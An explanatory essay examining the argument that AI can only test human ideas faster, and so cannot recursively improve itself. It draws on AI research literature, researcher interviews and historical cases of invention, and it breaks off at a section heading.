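# Is recursive self-improvement possible, or can AI only test human ideas faster?

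## What is the argument that AI can only test human ideas faster?

In recursive self-improvement, AI systems improve the process that produces AI, so that each generation is better at making the next. This was mainly a thought experiment for decades, but it became a practical matter when AI companies began to hand much of the programming behind new models to their existing models. A common objection is that self-improvement cannot go far, because people designed the experiments that led to past breakthroughs, and AI only runs such experiments faster.

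### How a laboratory improves a model

A language model is the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Engineers train it with a program that repeatedly has the network predict the next word in a text, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After an enormous number of predictions, the network can write, program and answer questions. Further training on narrower tasks makes it better at particular jobs. An AI agent is a language model that works through many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor.

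A company can get a better model by using more computing power for training, or by finding methods that get more out of the same computing power, such as cleaner data or a better network design. Researchers measure progress in these methods as algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given level of capability. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) estimate that better methods cut the training time needed to match OpenAI's GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019, when the model was released, and 2026.

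Researchers look for better methods by repeating a cycle in which they choose a question, form a hypothesis, design a test, run it, judge the result and decide what to do next. Suppose a researcher wonders why a model learns so slowly from web pages. She suspects that near-identical pages waste computing power, so she trains two small models on equal budgets, one on all the pages and one without the near-copies, and compares their scores. She judges whether the gap is bigger than chance would produce, and whether it would persist in a model a thousand times larger. If she thinks so, she pays for a bigger run.

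An agent in late 2026 can write the filter, launch both training runs and plot the scores with little help. The objection concerns the rest of the cycle: wondering about the web pages, suspecting the copies, and deciding that the result deserves a bigger run. These steps take research taste, the skill of choosing which questions and experiments are worth the effort.

### What recursive self-improvement means

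The mathematician I. J. Good made the classic argument for recursive self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

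The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term "recursive self-improvement", used it in a narrower sense. In *Recursive Self-Improvement* (2008), he says recursion happens when an AI takes on the problem of redesigning its own cognitive algorithms. For example, writing a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories may look like an ordinary programming task, but an AI that runs on the old algorithm can install the new one and start its next task with a better memory. Yudkowsky distinguishes this from humanity's invention of farming or science, which left human brains as they were.

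The term is now used more loosely. An online forum post, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build a successor from scratch, from a "hard" version, in which a model changes its own design while keeping its memories and goals. AI companies mostly describe the easy version. The objection applies to both, since both require something to come up with a better design.

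There is a further ambiguity about how much has to happen before the term applies. Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, pull apart four things that people often run together:

- **A feedback loop** exists when a system's output today becomes its input tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have some (engineers design computer chips on computers), and AI has had them for a long time.
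- **Full automation of research** becomes possible when AI can make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at the same cost. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reserves "recursive self-improvement" for something close to this, a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously.
- **Self-sustaining acceleration** means AI progress that keeps speeding up without more human researchers or more computing power.
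- **An intelligence explosion**, in the strict mathematical sense, means capabilities that go to infinity in finite time. Most people use the phrase for anything very fast.

A feedback loop clearly exists already, so an objection to recursive self-improvement has to address one of the other three. Any one of these can also hold without the others. Cunningham and colleagues fault Good's "unquestionably" on this point, because progress could slow down even with machines doing all the research, if each new idea is harder to find than the last.

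### The argument in four premises

Stated carefully, the objection runs as follows:

1. Past breakthroughs came from people who chose the questions and designed the experiments.
2. AI has so far sped up the running of such experiments.
3. Faster testing does not supply new ideas.
4. Self-improvement needs a steady supply of new ideas.

Therefore AI will not improve itself recursively, however fast it becomes at testing.

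Premise 1 is a claim about history. Yang makes a version of it for AI in a Stanford doctoral dissertation, *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which lists three ways in which human creators limit what models can do. One is that training methods extend only to the algorithms that human researchers can discover and explore. Yang sees this as a reason to automate the search for algorithms, whereas proponents of the objection expect such automation to fail because of much the same fact.

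Premise 2 was a fair description of at least one leading laboratory in the spring of 2026. An Anthropic employee described the work there as "humans have ideas, and the models are able to implement, test and evaluate them" about ten times faster than before. Anthropic also has a standard test of how well models run experiments, separate from the rest of research. The company gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to get the same result in less time, with the goal and the correctness checks fixed in advance. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the original code was, so the comparison between models and with the human is more informative than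 the number itself. Anthropic reports that large gaps remain, in engineering as well as research, when Claude has to use judgement to choose the goal.

But premise 2 describes only the situation so far, which is changing, and it doesn't rule out that models will later take over the other steps of the cycle.

Premise 3 is trivially true in the simplest case. The two training runs in the web-page example can show whether near-copies matter, but the question has to come from somewhere else. But tests can also lead to new ideas. A surprising result often prompts the next hypothesis, and a procedure that produces thousands of candidates and keeps those that pass a check (generate and test, for short) can end up with a design that nobody proposed. Good had already noticed that the line between imagination and routine is unstable. He wrote that machines have the advantage in speed and accuracy for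 routine calculation, and people in imagination, but that much of the imagination in chess reduces to routine, because ideas that take imagination in an amateur are routine for a master.

Some real cases support premise 4. Yudkowsky cites EURISKO, an early AI program that could modify its own rules of thumb. The modified rules worked noticeably better and even produced a few further improvements, but then the improvements stopped. A clearer case is a program that optimises other programs, which gains speed only once when applied to itself. Each program used up the limited stock of improvements within its reach. Premise 4 doesn't specify where new ideas have to come from. If people can keep supplying them, a fast tester still has plenty to work on, and Anthropic says that its staff, working with the models, now have far more ideas than they can pursue.

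Grant all four premises, and it is still unclear how strong a conclusion they support. There are at least three candidates.

The conclusion that recursive self-improvement is **impossible in principle** requires the further premise that no machine could ever originate ideas of the required kind. Premises 1 and 2 describe only the past, so supporting this further premise would take a separate argument about machines in general.

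One version of the argument claims only that today's neural networks, trained as companies now train them, lack something needed to come up with ideas. Evidence from current models bears directly on this claim, but the claim could become outdated because models and training methods change within months.

On one view, recursive self-improvement is possible but weak. AI does contribute ideas, but each round of improvement yields less than the one before. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) illustrates the threshold for self-sustaining improvement with the first human-made nuclear chain reaction, in 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the neutron count doubled every two minutes. Had the average been slightly below one, the count would have levelled off. Similarly, an AI below the threshold would improve itself for a while before the gains stopped.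 In Cunningham and colleagues' rough calculation, present feedback loops are too weak to sustain acceleration by themselves, though they are getting stronger.

Much confusion comes from giving evidence for weak returns, or for a limit of current models, and then announcing impossibility.

### Were the human ideas essential, or the experiments?

Premise 1 is, in effect, that human-designed experiments drove progress. This could mean either that progress came from humans designing the experiments or that it came from the experiments themselves.

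If the stress is on "human-designed", the ideas were the essential part. Someone had to suspect that near-copies were wasting computing power, and a thousand agents without that idea would have tested other things. A laboratory that lost its scientists but kept its agents and computers would stall. The objection depends on this reading. An AI that repeatedly chose good questions without people steering it would refute the objection.

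With the stress on "experiments", the argument is that thinking alone does not produce progress. The researcher's suspicion was of little use until two models had finished training, and many equally plausible suspicions turn out to be wrong. This is an old point about science, and Good accepted it for AI. He expected the design of an ultraintelligent machine to depend on "speculation, theory, and experiment", with the share of speculation highest at the start. But the need for experiments applies equally to human geniuses. An AI with excellent research taste would meet that need by running experiments, and would then be limited by experimental compute, the computing power available for trying out ideas.

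The two readings predict different bottlenecks. If ideas are scarce, a company that is making slow progress should hire better scientists, because more computers will help only a little. If experiments are scarce, the company should buy more computers, and even an AI with brilliant ideas will spend much of its time waiting for results. Both could be true in part. However, evidence that experiments were indispensable is not evidence that people were, and the objection is much weaker when it relies on that inference.

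### Who holds which view

Zitong Yang comes close to making this argument, though he is working to overcome the limitation. He told the German magazine *Der Spiegel* in June 2026 that algorithmic self-improvement still depends on humans. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026) reports his two reasons. First, people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve, whereas a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would break it down into smaller tasks by itself. Second, if an AI cannot tell whether what it has made is any good, self-improvement may stop after one round. Yang calls this "the real gap" on the way to autonomous systems.

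In the slides for his doctoral defence, Yang (2026) describes an automated researcher. A language model proposes ideas in plain English, a second component turns them into code, and the scores from the training runs inform the next batch of ideas. When the task was to train a model in mathematical reasoning, the system raised accuracy from 48.0% to 69.4%, just above a human expert's 68.8%. On a second task, training a small model as quickly as possible, it cut the time from 36.9 minutes to 19.7, but the human record was 2.1. Yang's explanation is that human researchers are stronger but AI researchers "work too hard", so quantity makes up for quality. People had chosen the problem and the score in both tasks, which fits his point about goals.

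Yang's doubts concern present models. The slides end with the question of whether AI can become stronger than its creator, and the answer given is "Absolutely yes!" This is supported by an analogy with Einstein's theory of gravity, whose equations implied an expanding universe. Einstein altered them in 1917 to avoid that result, but Edwin Hubble's observations in 1929 vindicated the original version. The analogy shows that a creation can contain more than its creator saw in it, but it is weaker evidence that the creation can find the next theory, since people derived the consequences and an astronomer checked them. By the summer Yang sounded less sure. Schlak describes him as uncertain whether AI models will ever be able to optimise themselves autonomously.

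Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades, has no such hesitation. "The only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power," he told Schlak. More than twenty years ago he proposed a machine that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change was an improvement. This is a very strict form of verification, but hardly a practical one, because such proofs are extremely hard to construct. Schmidhuber now expects the real leap to come when AI can handle the physical world, with robots that operate tools and build more robots. His confidence is therefore about ideas, and he assumes that the machines will have to act on the world and learn from it.

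Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, works on open-ended algorithms, which are programs that keep finding harder problems for themselves. He compares them to scientists, who run an experiment, check whether the data support the hypothesis, and pick the next experiment. Clune says that solutions exist for all the obstacles and need only refinement, but he estimates the chance of a self-improving AI at only about 10% within two years and 50% within five. He also has money at stake because he co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a startup that raised more than 650 million dollars within a few months to build such a system.

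In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) asks what the "self" in self-improvement is supposed to be. He points out that much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics came from training on tasks whose answers a program can check. This training makes text that led to a correct answer more likely in the next round. Progress on such tasks does not imply progress on the other abilities that self-improvement needs. Salvaggio adds that a swarm of agents is many copies of one training run, so a loop fed only by its own output would converge, much as a microphone next to its own loudspeaker ends in a howl. Recursion needs varied input, which he considers difficult but not impossible to arrange.

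The argument depends on what the "self" is. If it is a model training on its own text, the comparison with the microphone is apt. If it is a whole laboratory, with computers that train and measure new models, each experiment brings in information that was not already in the model, so the loop is open. The worry then is whether the agents would choose experiments varied enough to learn much from.

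The best evidence of what people other than these few think comes from interviews. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, for 40 to 60 minutes each, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five came from elsewhere in industry or from nonprofits.

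Fifteen of the 25 participants distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, as the objection does, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two participants argued that generating ideas is easy for AI but telling good ones from bad is hard, which is close to Yang's worry about verification. Computing power came up as a possible limit in eleven interviews, so the view that experiments are the scarce part also had some support.

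Company researchers mostly saw a fairly clear path to automated AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often saw fundamental obstacles that would take conceptual breakthroughs to remove. But one of the most confident statements came from a professor, who pictured AI searching through the many decisions in building a model and saw no obstacle to automating a PhD student's work. One professor attributed the difference between the groups to academia's culture of scepticism, and a former company researcher said that people inside the laboratories had watched earlier objections turn out false. More sceptical participants noted that companies that answer to investors have reasons to exaggerate.

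One or two researchers denied outright that recursive improvement is possible. Field and colleagues are inconsistent about the number. They write in their abstract that researchers agreed it is possible, in a passage on constraints that all but one acknowledged this, and in a passage on risk that two clearly dismissed it. Doubts about speed were far more common, and sixteen transcripts contain scepticism on technical grounds about explosive growth.

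These counts deserve some caution because only 14% of those invited took part. The interviewers found many of them through papers and workshops on self-improving AI or through personal recommendations, so people who consider the whole subject silly are probably missing. The interviews also took place before any 2026 model was released. Still, one PhD student gave an informed version of the objection, arguing that current language models could not produce paradigm-shifting ideas, partly because nobody can reliably recognise such an idea before it has worked. The same student expected AI to find significantly more efficient ways of pretraining models (the first and most expensive stage of training) within one or two years.

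## Where did breakthroughs in science and engineering come from?

Premise 1 of the objection is that past breakthroughs came from people who chose the questions and designed the experiments. This is broadly true, but some breakthroughs relied much more on trials than others. Albert Einstein ran no experiments on gravity, while Alwin Mittasch's team ran thousands to find a single catalyst. The balance between ideas and trials matters because, according to the objection, AI can run the trials but can't come up with the ideas.

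### A theory that came before its tests

General relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is probably the best example of a breakthrough made by thinking. Einstein posed the problem himself. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly across any distance, but Einstein's 1905 work implied that no influence travels faster than light. Few physicists treated the conflict as urgent. Einstein had the decisive idea in 1907, at his desk in the Swiss patent office, when he realised that someone in free fall does not feel their own weight. If falling cancels gravity, then gravity might be an effect of the shape of space and time. He needed eight more years to turn this into equations, using geometry that Bernhard Riemann had worked out in the 1850s.

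Einstein still relied partly on observations. He started from the old finding that all bodies fall at the same rate. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit turns about 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Einstein's draft theory of 1913 gave only 18. The final version, in November 1915, gave 43 without being adjusted to fit. In 1919 two British expeditions photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse and found that their light bent by roughly the amount Einstein had predicted, which was twice the amount calculated from Newton's theory. Einstein needed no new experiment to find the theory, but an old measurement counted against his incorrect draft, and the eclipse measurements did much to convince everyone else.

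Discoveries made by thought alone are rare. Krauss, in *Redefining the scientific method*, examined major discoveries since 1900 and found that 23% used no experiment, 17% tested no hypothesis and 6% used no observation. The 6% is closer to a measure of pure thought, because the 23% would include discoveries made only by watching the sky.

### Searches with a guiding idea

Wilbur and Orville Wright took up a problem that others had already worked on. People had tried to fly for centuries, and Otto Lilienthal had made some 2,000 glides before a crash killed him in 1896. The Wrights' decisive idea was about control. Most rivals wanted an aircraft that would stay level by itself, but the Wrights, who built bicycles, thought a pilot could learn to balance an unstable one. In 1899 Wilbur twisted a long cardboard box and saw that twisting a pair of wings in the same way could make an aircraft roll.

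The Wright brothers turned to a wind tunnel later, after their 1901 glider produced about a third of the lift they had calculated. Engineers of the time calculated lift by multiplying a constant for air pressure by the wing's area, the square of the speed and a coefficient for the wing's shape. The brothers began to doubt the published values, so they built a tunnel from a wooden box and a fan and tested up to 200 small wings in about two months. Their measurements showed that the accepted constant was about 50% too high, and that long, narrow wings worked better than the short, broad ones they had been flying. The 1902 glider, with wings based on the new tables, performed much as they had calculated, and they flew a powered aircraft in December 1903. Their aim and method of control did not come from the tunnel, but nobody at the time could have worked out those measurements by reasoning.

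Thomas Edison's search for a lamp filament is the usual example of trial and error, and by his own account he tested 6,000 plant materials. Inventors had been making electric lamps with glowing filaments for decades, and Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, notes that these often worked but were impractical. Edison wanted to light a whole district from one power station, which raised the problem of how much copper the wires would need. A lamp with power *P* and resistance *R* draws a current *I*, where *I*² = *P*/*R*. Wires with resistance *r* waste *I*²*r*, which equals *Pr*/*R*. If the lamp's resistance is a hundred times higher, the wires can have a hundredth of the cross-sectional area for the same waste. Edison therefore knew to look for a thin filament with high resistance, when most earlier lamps had low resistance.

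In October 1879 a carbonised cotton thread burned for more than 13 hours in Edison's lamp. Edison's team tested most of the plant materials later, and the best of them, bamboo, lasted over 1,200 hours by the end of 1880. Trials made the lamp last about 90 times as long, but a calculation had already narrowed the range they had to cover.

An even more thorough search produced the catalyst for the Haber–Bosch process, which makes ammonia for fertiliser from nitrogen and hydrogen. The question came from farming. Harvests had to grow with the population, but according to BASF's *Who we are*, natural deposits of nitrogen fertiliser, above all Chilean saltpetre, were in danger of running out. Fritz Haber's approach was to combine the gases under high pressure over a metal catalyst. Potter notes that Wilhelm Ostwald had already tried much the same thing and failed.

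Haber brought his process to BASF, a German chemical company, in 1908. He had found that two metals, osmium and uranium, sped up the reaction well, but neither suited a factory. Bosch (1932), in *The development of the chemical high pressure method*, recalled that the world's supply of osmium was a few kilograms, and that oxygen and water spoiled the uranium.

Mittasch, who led the search for a substitute, hypothesized that the metal catalyst briefly forms a nitride, a compound with nitrogen, during the reaction. According to Beer's *Mittasch, Alwin*, he also remembered from an abandoned project that nitrides form best in the presence of certain stable oxides. This suggested trying mixtures, whereas earlier catalysts had been pure elements. The company built small test reactors and kept 24 of them running day and night for years. Lernhelfer's *Alwin Mittasch* puts the total at 20,000 trials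 of more than 3,000 substances. The best catalyst was iron with oxides of aluminium and potassium, which worked much better than the plain iron chemists had used before.

Nobody could have tested every mixture, since fifty candidate ingredients allow 19,600 combinations of three, even with the proportions fixed. The team started from Mittasch's guess and found a good recipe by trial long before anyone could fully explain why it worked. The process has changed little for over a century, and the Fritz Haber Institute's *Behind the scenes of ammonia synthesis* (2025) reports recent progress in working out how the catalyst's ingredients interact.

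The same approach did not work for the reactor. The first production tubes burst after 80 hours. Carl Bosch, the engineer in charge, had begun his career as a metallurgist, and examination under a microscope showed that hydrogen had entered the steel and removed its carbon, leaving it brittle. The team then tested all the metals that might protect the steel, but each one either broke down or let hydrogen through.

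So Bosch stopped trying to keep hydrogen out of the steel and divided the reactor wall's two jobs, sealing in the gas and withstanding the pressure, between separate parts. A thin lining of soft steel sealed in the gas, except for a little hydrogen that seeped through. A strong outer jacket withstood the pressure, and holes drilled in it let the hydrogen escape before it could do damage. The first reactor of this kind worked in 1911. Later studies found special steels that resist hydrogen, so a longer search might also have succeeded, but reframing the problem produced a solution sooner, and one that worked more generally.

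### An accident

The discovery of penicillin began with a chance observation, not a research question. In September 1928 Alexander Fleming came back from holiday to his London laboratory and found mould on a dish of bacteria, with the bacteria near it dissolving. Fleming's contribution was to decide that this was worth pursuing. He had been prepared for it to some extent by his earlier discovery of lysozyme, an enzyme in tears and mucus that dissolves some bacteria. Others, including John Tyndall in the 1870s and Ernest Duchesne in the 1890s, had already seen moulds suppress bacteria, but little had come of it.

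Little came of Fleming's observation for about ten years because he could not purify penicillin. Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford in 1939. In May 1940, their team infected eight mice with deadly bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. Only those four survived the night. American researchers later tested moulds from many places in search of higher yields, and one of the best came from a melon in Peoria, Illinois.

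Penicillin evolved in a mould, and no chemist designed it. People had the research taste to see that a contaminated culture dish mattered, and they then did a great deal of testing.

### Would someone else have found it?

If penicillin depended on Fleming's decision not to throw away a dish, discovery may depend heavily on particular minds. Historians can test this idea by looking for discoveries that two or more people made independently. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (Ogburn and Thomas, 1922) lists 148 such cases, including calculus and the discovery of Neptune, and argues that inventions become inevitable once the preconditions are in place.

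In a 1961 paper quoted in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, the sociologist Robert Merton hypothesized that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", meaning discoveries that several people make independently. He included those that appear to have a single discoverer. Henry Cavendish, for example, left many of his results unpublished, and other scientists found them again.

A list of independent discoveries of the same thing doesn't show how common they are. Merton (1963) recognised this problem in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, where he argued that discoveries are inevitable only under certain conditions, which nobody has identified well. Historians know who solved a problem but usually not how many others worked on it and failed.

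Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* collects several estimates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said someone had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where almost all teams deposit their results in a shared database before publication, 2.9% of proteins had more than one independent discoverer.

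These rates imply that, for most ordinary research ideas, nobody else would publish the same idea within 20 years. If the chance that somebody else publishes an idea is *p* each year, the chance that nobody does so for 20 years is (1 − *p*)²⁰. This is 67% when *p* is 2% and 54% when *p* is 3%. Clancy uses a *p* of 10% to illustrate an important idea that many people are pursuing, and the chance then falls to 12%.

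Important ideas seem to attract more competitors. Of about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, Potter found that 105 had multiple efforts behind them and 72 had more than one success or near-success. The figure of 105 is generous because it counts mere descriptions as efforts, such as a 1926 patent for a transistor that was almost certainly impossible to build at the time. But even 72 is 38% of the inventions, far above Clancy's rates for ordinary papers. An article in INSEAD Knowledge also mentions simultaneous discoveries that won the Nobel Prize in medicine in 1975, 1993 and 2019.

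Some evidence also suggests that inventors are close to interchangeable. *Convergence* (Kelly, 2010) credits this finding to the psychologist Dean Simonton, who studied how many discoveries had two independent discoverers, how many had three, and so on. The counts fit a Poisson distribution, the pattern that chance produces when many people each have a small probability of success. However, an invention is not inevitable just because inventors are interchangeable. If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, a Poisson distribution implies that 37% of them have none.

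Clancy and Potter disagree about discoveries whose importance becomes clear only afterwards. Clancy thinks these could easily have been missed, because few people are looking for them, and penicillin fits his description. Potter is less worried, because his list includes inventions of this kind and a high proportion of the whole list were invented independently by more than one person. But he didn't separate these inventions from the rest, and he calls his evidence weak.

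Individual scientists still affect how soon a discovery comes. Merton held that a scientific genius is equivalent to many less talented scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. *Multiple Discovery*, a 1999 encyclopedia entry, presents the critics' objection that such accounts explain neither creativity nor the discoveries that only one person made. General relativity is a mixed case. David Hilbert was close to the same equations in November 1915, but he was using Einstein's framing of the problem, having heard him lecture on it that summer.

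If Merton is right, many lesser scientists can make up for the lack of a brilliant one, and Yang said something similar about automated researchers that "work too hard". But Merton's lesser scientists had different teachers and habits, so Salvaggio's worry about swarms of identical agents applies here. History gives that worry some support, because separate communities do not simply duplicate each other. During the First World War, journals and scientists stopped moving freely between the two sides, and a study that Clancy describes found that the topics of their papers drifted further apart each year. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis was stuck on one problem for 20 years, and when the Cold War ended he learned that Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on problems like it.

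### New instruments and new theories

People often make the same discovery at the same time because they have just acquired the same tool. Within about three years of the telescope's appearance in 1608, four observers had independently seen spots on the Sun. Edison and his English rival Joseph Swan both needed recently improved vacuum pumps to keep the filaments in their light bulbs from burning up.

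People have long disagreed about how much of science advances through new tools rather than new concepts. Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) encouraged people to see the great changes in science as changes of concept. The historian Peter Galison, in *Image and Logic* (1997), instead told the story of modern physics through its detectors and the people who built them. The physicist Freeman Dyson leaned towards Galison. He counted about twenty revolutions in the past 500 years driven by new tools and only seven driven by new concepts, including those of Copernicus, Darwin and Einstein. According to Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*, his thesis is that tools drive revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more. The Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings' *microwaves magnetism and machine grease* makes a similar case using X-ray crystallography and nuclear magnetic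 resonance, two techniques for working out the structure of molecules.

Dyson's count depends on his own judgement of what makes a revolution. Krauss's data are more systematic, and all the major discoveries in them required sophisticated methods or instruments. Krauss's *How nobel-prize breakthroughs in economics emerge* finds that new research methods, such as randomised trials, also brought about the major advances in economics, which uses little hardware. But "methods" includes statistical techniques, which are themselves ideas, so these findings don't show that tools matter more than theories.

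With the right tool, a discovery depends less on who is looking, since almost anyone with a telescope could see sunspots. Tools matter less for discoveries like relativity. Einstein and the French mathematician Henri Poincaré were both immersed in the technology of time signals in 1905, but Dyson, quoted on Quotewise, says that neither these tools nor the mathematics of electrodynamics was enough by itself to lead them to their discoveries. In the end, Dyson did not want to choose between Kuhn and Galison, writing that "both pictures are true and neither is complete" (quoted in the blog post *kuhn and galison*, 2019).

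Instruments also need inventors, of course. A proponent of the objection can accept everything Dyson wrote and reply that people designed the telescopes.

### What an all-human record can show

That reply runs into a problem with the whole historical record, which is that until very recently only people could do research. The record up to 1900 was certain to contain only human discoverers if only humans can make discoveries, and just as certain to if a suitable machine could make them but nobody had built one. It therefore gives no reason to prefer either hypothesis, just as the fact that people had done every multiplication in history by 1600 was no evidence against calculating machines.

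Computers have existed since the 1940s, and for most of that time they made few discoveries without close human direction. A defender of the objection could fairly cite this record, but it is weak evidence about machines that can read a scientific paper or write a program from a description in English, because for decades computers could do neither.

Multiple discovery suggests that science rarely needs one particular person. To find something that several people are close to finding, a machine would need to match a competent specialist in the field, not Newton. But multiple discovery doesn't settle whether a machine could do this, because all the co-discoverers were trained human beings.

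The record is better evidence about what discovery requires, whether people or machines do it. Blind trial and error was not enough in any of the five cases, although it came fairly close in Mittasch's search. Four of them depended on a new framing, or at least a good guess, that made the problem tractable, and penicillin depended on someone noticing an unexpected result. These cases are famous and were chosen partly for their differences, so they can't show how common each route to discovery is. Krauss's 6% is a rough estimate of how often discoveries come from thought alone, and even general relativity is not a clean example of that.

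The cases also bear on premise 3, that faster testing does not supply new ideas. Bosch redesigned his reactor after the protective metals failed, and the Wrights questioned the published tables because their glider flew badly. In both cases a failed test showed which assumption to drop, so faster testing would have helped them find it sooner. Someone still had to work out what the failure meant, and the history of science cannot show whether a machine could do so.

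### Machines that made better machines

Recursive self-improvement has loose precedents in technologies that improved their own production under human direction. James Watt's steam engine needed a cylinder round enough to keep steam from leaking past the piston, and workshops could not make one until the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a better boring machine in the 1770s. Watt's partner reported that a cylinder 50 inches across was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. One of the first engines went to Wilkinson's works, where it blew air into a furnace that made more iron.

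Machine tools, the lathes and planing machines that shape metal parts, were used to make better machine tools. Nineteenth-century engineers had ways to make parts more accurate than the tools they used. To make a flat plate without one to copy, a worker rubbed two plates together and scraped away the high spots until they matched. They might still be curved, with one domed and the other hollow, so the worker made a third plate and scraped all three until every pair matched. Two domed plates cannot match, nor can two hollow ones, so all three had to be flat. Joseph Whitworth, who popularised the method, exhibited a machine in 1851 that could measure differences of a millionth of an inch.

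The three plates are a small example of a process whose output is more accurate than any of its inputs. Any careful worker could do the checking, but a person had to think of using a third plate. Similarly, a lathe could cut the parts for a better lathe, but people designed the better one.

Engineers drew the first chips by hand. As chips grew to thousands and then millions of parts, software took over much of the layout and checking, and this software ran on computers built from earlier chips. This loop has run for about half a century, and chips have improved enormously. But chip companies also hired many more researchers to keep up the pace, and people still decided what the next chip should do.

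## Where did the advances in AI itself come from?

The modern period of AI began in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto ran an old neural network design on chips made for video games. They entered the network, AlexNet, in a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, with five guesses allowed per photograph. AlexNet missed the right category 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the best rival.

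AlexNet was a convolutional network, which slides the same small pattern detectors across an image. Researchers had built such networks since the 1980s and trained them in much the same way, but with far fewer labelled pictures and much slower computers. By 2012 another team had collected more than a million labelled photographs, and two graphics chips could train AlexNet's 60 million weights in under a week. With little guidance from theory, the Toronto team added several tricks and tested which ones helped. A group in Schmidhuber's laboratory had already won smaller image contests in 2011 with networks trained on graphics chips. Many computer vision specialists had dismissed neural networks, but computing power and data made this advance possible for the researchers who had kept working on them.

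### The transformer and mixtures of experts

Before 2017 most language models were recurrent networks, usually a 1997 design called the LSTM. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time, finishing each word before starting the next, and keeps a running summary that tends to lose details from early in the text. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio gave a recurrent translation network a mechanism called attention, which let it look back at every word of the original sentence. Three years later eight researchers, most of them at Google, removed the recurrent part, kept the attention, and called the result the transformer.

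For each word, a transformer computes a query, a key and a value, each of which is a list of numbers. It compares the word's query with the keys of the other words to get match scores, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The word "it" can draw mostly on the noun it refers to, however far back that noun is. During training, the transformer processes all the words of a text at once, which suits graphics chips.

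The designers had good reason to expect faster training. They had no theory predicting that the network would also learn better, and they settled the details by testing variants. A team at Facebook had published a translation network without recurrence a month earlier, so the idea of removing recurrence was probably easy to arrive at. Later refinements had even less theory behind them. When Noam Shazeer, one of the eight designers, reported in 2020 that a modified layer worked better, he offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". Many current models use that layer.

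Shazeer also helped to revive mixture-of-experts models, which date from 1991. In these, a small router sends each word to a few of many sub-networks, called experts, so a model can have far more weights without doing more arithmetic per word. This became worthwhile as growing computing power allowed models large enough for arithmetic to be the main constraint. In 2017 Shazeer and his colleagues found that the router kept choosing the same few experts, which then got more training and were chosen even more often. Through trial and error, they got the method to work by adding a penalty for uneven use.

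### Scaling laws

In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many language models of different sizes and found that prediction error falls along a smooth curve as models get bigger. Researchers at DeepMind later wrote the curve as *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ, where *L* is the error, *N* the number of weights, *D* the amount of training text, and *E* the error that no model can remove. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. Training takes roughly 6*ND* operations, so with a fixed amount of computation, a bigger model has to be trained on less text.

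Kaplan's team recommended using ten times the computing power to train a model 5.5 times bigger on only 1.8 times as much text. In 2022 the DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and the amount of text should each grow by about 3.2 times. It then built Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier model Gopher and was trained on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla performed better than Gopher with the same computing power.

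*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), by Steven Byrnes, suggests that the correction took two years because the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and because exposing it took many expensive runs. The original law and the correction were both measurements. Somebody had to ask the question, but the answer came from a large, systematic set of trials.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

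OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, drew wide attention to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. This training makes the kinds of attempts that succeed more likely. The basic algorithm dates from 1992.

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training method that raised an ordinary pretrained model's accuracy on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%. During training, the model began to write longer solutions and to go back over its work, which nobody had programmed it to do. DeepSeek also reported failures with two more elaborate methods. One graded every step of a solution, and the other searched a tree of possible continuations, as game-playing programs do.

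Researchers found the simple method through experiments, but its success also depended on scale. A weak model almost never reaches a right answer on a hard problem, so training has little to reinforce. Years of spending on pretraining had produced models that sometimes solved such problems.

### How much of the gain came from a few ideas

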